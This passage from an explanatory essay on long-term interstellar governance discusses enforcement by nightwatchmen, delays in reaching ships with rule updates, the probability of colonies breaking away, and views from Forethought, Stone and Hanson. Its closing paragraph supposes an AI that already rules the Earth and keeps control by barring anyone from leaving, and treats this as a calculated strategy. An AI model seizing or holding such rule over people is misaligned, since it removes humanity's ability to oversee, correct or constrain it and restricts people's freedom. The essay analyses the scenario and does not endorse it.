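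This is the strongest answer to the problem of distance, because it lets the order prevent threats in every star system without waiting for a message. It also partly restores effective control, because the nightwatchmen decide who may leave to claim new territory and can perhaps collect taxes. The difficulty of interstellar invasion would then help the singleton, because outsiders would struggle to dislodge a nightwatchman that already controlled its system.

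Forethought admits that identical nightwatchmen could all share a bug. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one bug, but it would also make it more likely that some design was flawed. If ten independent designs each had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 9.6%. A single colony that escaped control could start sending out ships without nightwatchmen.

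Forethought also wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for instance after a vote by everyone. In a settled galaxy, collecting the votes at the centre and sending out the result would take about 100,000 years. Updates also have trouble catching ships that are still moving outward. If a message leaves Earth *t* years after the ships do, and they travel at an average speed *v*, it reaches them at:

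**years after departure = t / (1 − v/c)**

If ships leave at half the speed of light, a correction sent 1,000 years later reaches them 2,000 years after they left. If they travel at 99% of the speed of light, it reaches them after 100,000 years. Nightwatchmen would also have to tell real updates from forged ones without being able to check with the sender.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that a governance system must be in place before the first ships leave, mainly because one colony among many might eventually release something capable of destroying the whole galaxy. Stone says the requirements for this system "basically describe God", since it would have to know every way such a disaster could happen, observe any activity that might lead to one, and be able to stop it.

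The same arithmetic applies to a colony that only wants independence. Suppose each of 100 million star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of breaking away for good. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% in the first century, 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000. This assumes the systems break away independently of one another and the chance for each never falls. Well-designed nightwatchmen might make each system's chance far smaller, though a shared bug could make many systems break away together.

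It is uncertain how soon anyone would have to agree on the rules. Stone cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first interstellar mission was 2248. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes the widespread settlement of space as fairly likely within our lifetimes. An industrial explosion would make the earlier date more likely.

An AI that already ruled the Earth could avoid the problem of governing distant colonies by letting nobody leave. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to be strongly tempted to do this, because a single colony that escapes and keeps expanding can undo the government's success everywhere else. Enforcing a ban would be far easier than governing colonies, since a signal takes about eight hours to reach Neptune and return. The AI would give up the resources of other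 stars and be at a great disadvantage if it ever met aliens who had kept expanding. Hanson thinks that meeting might be a billion years away, too far off to matter much next to more immediate concerns.
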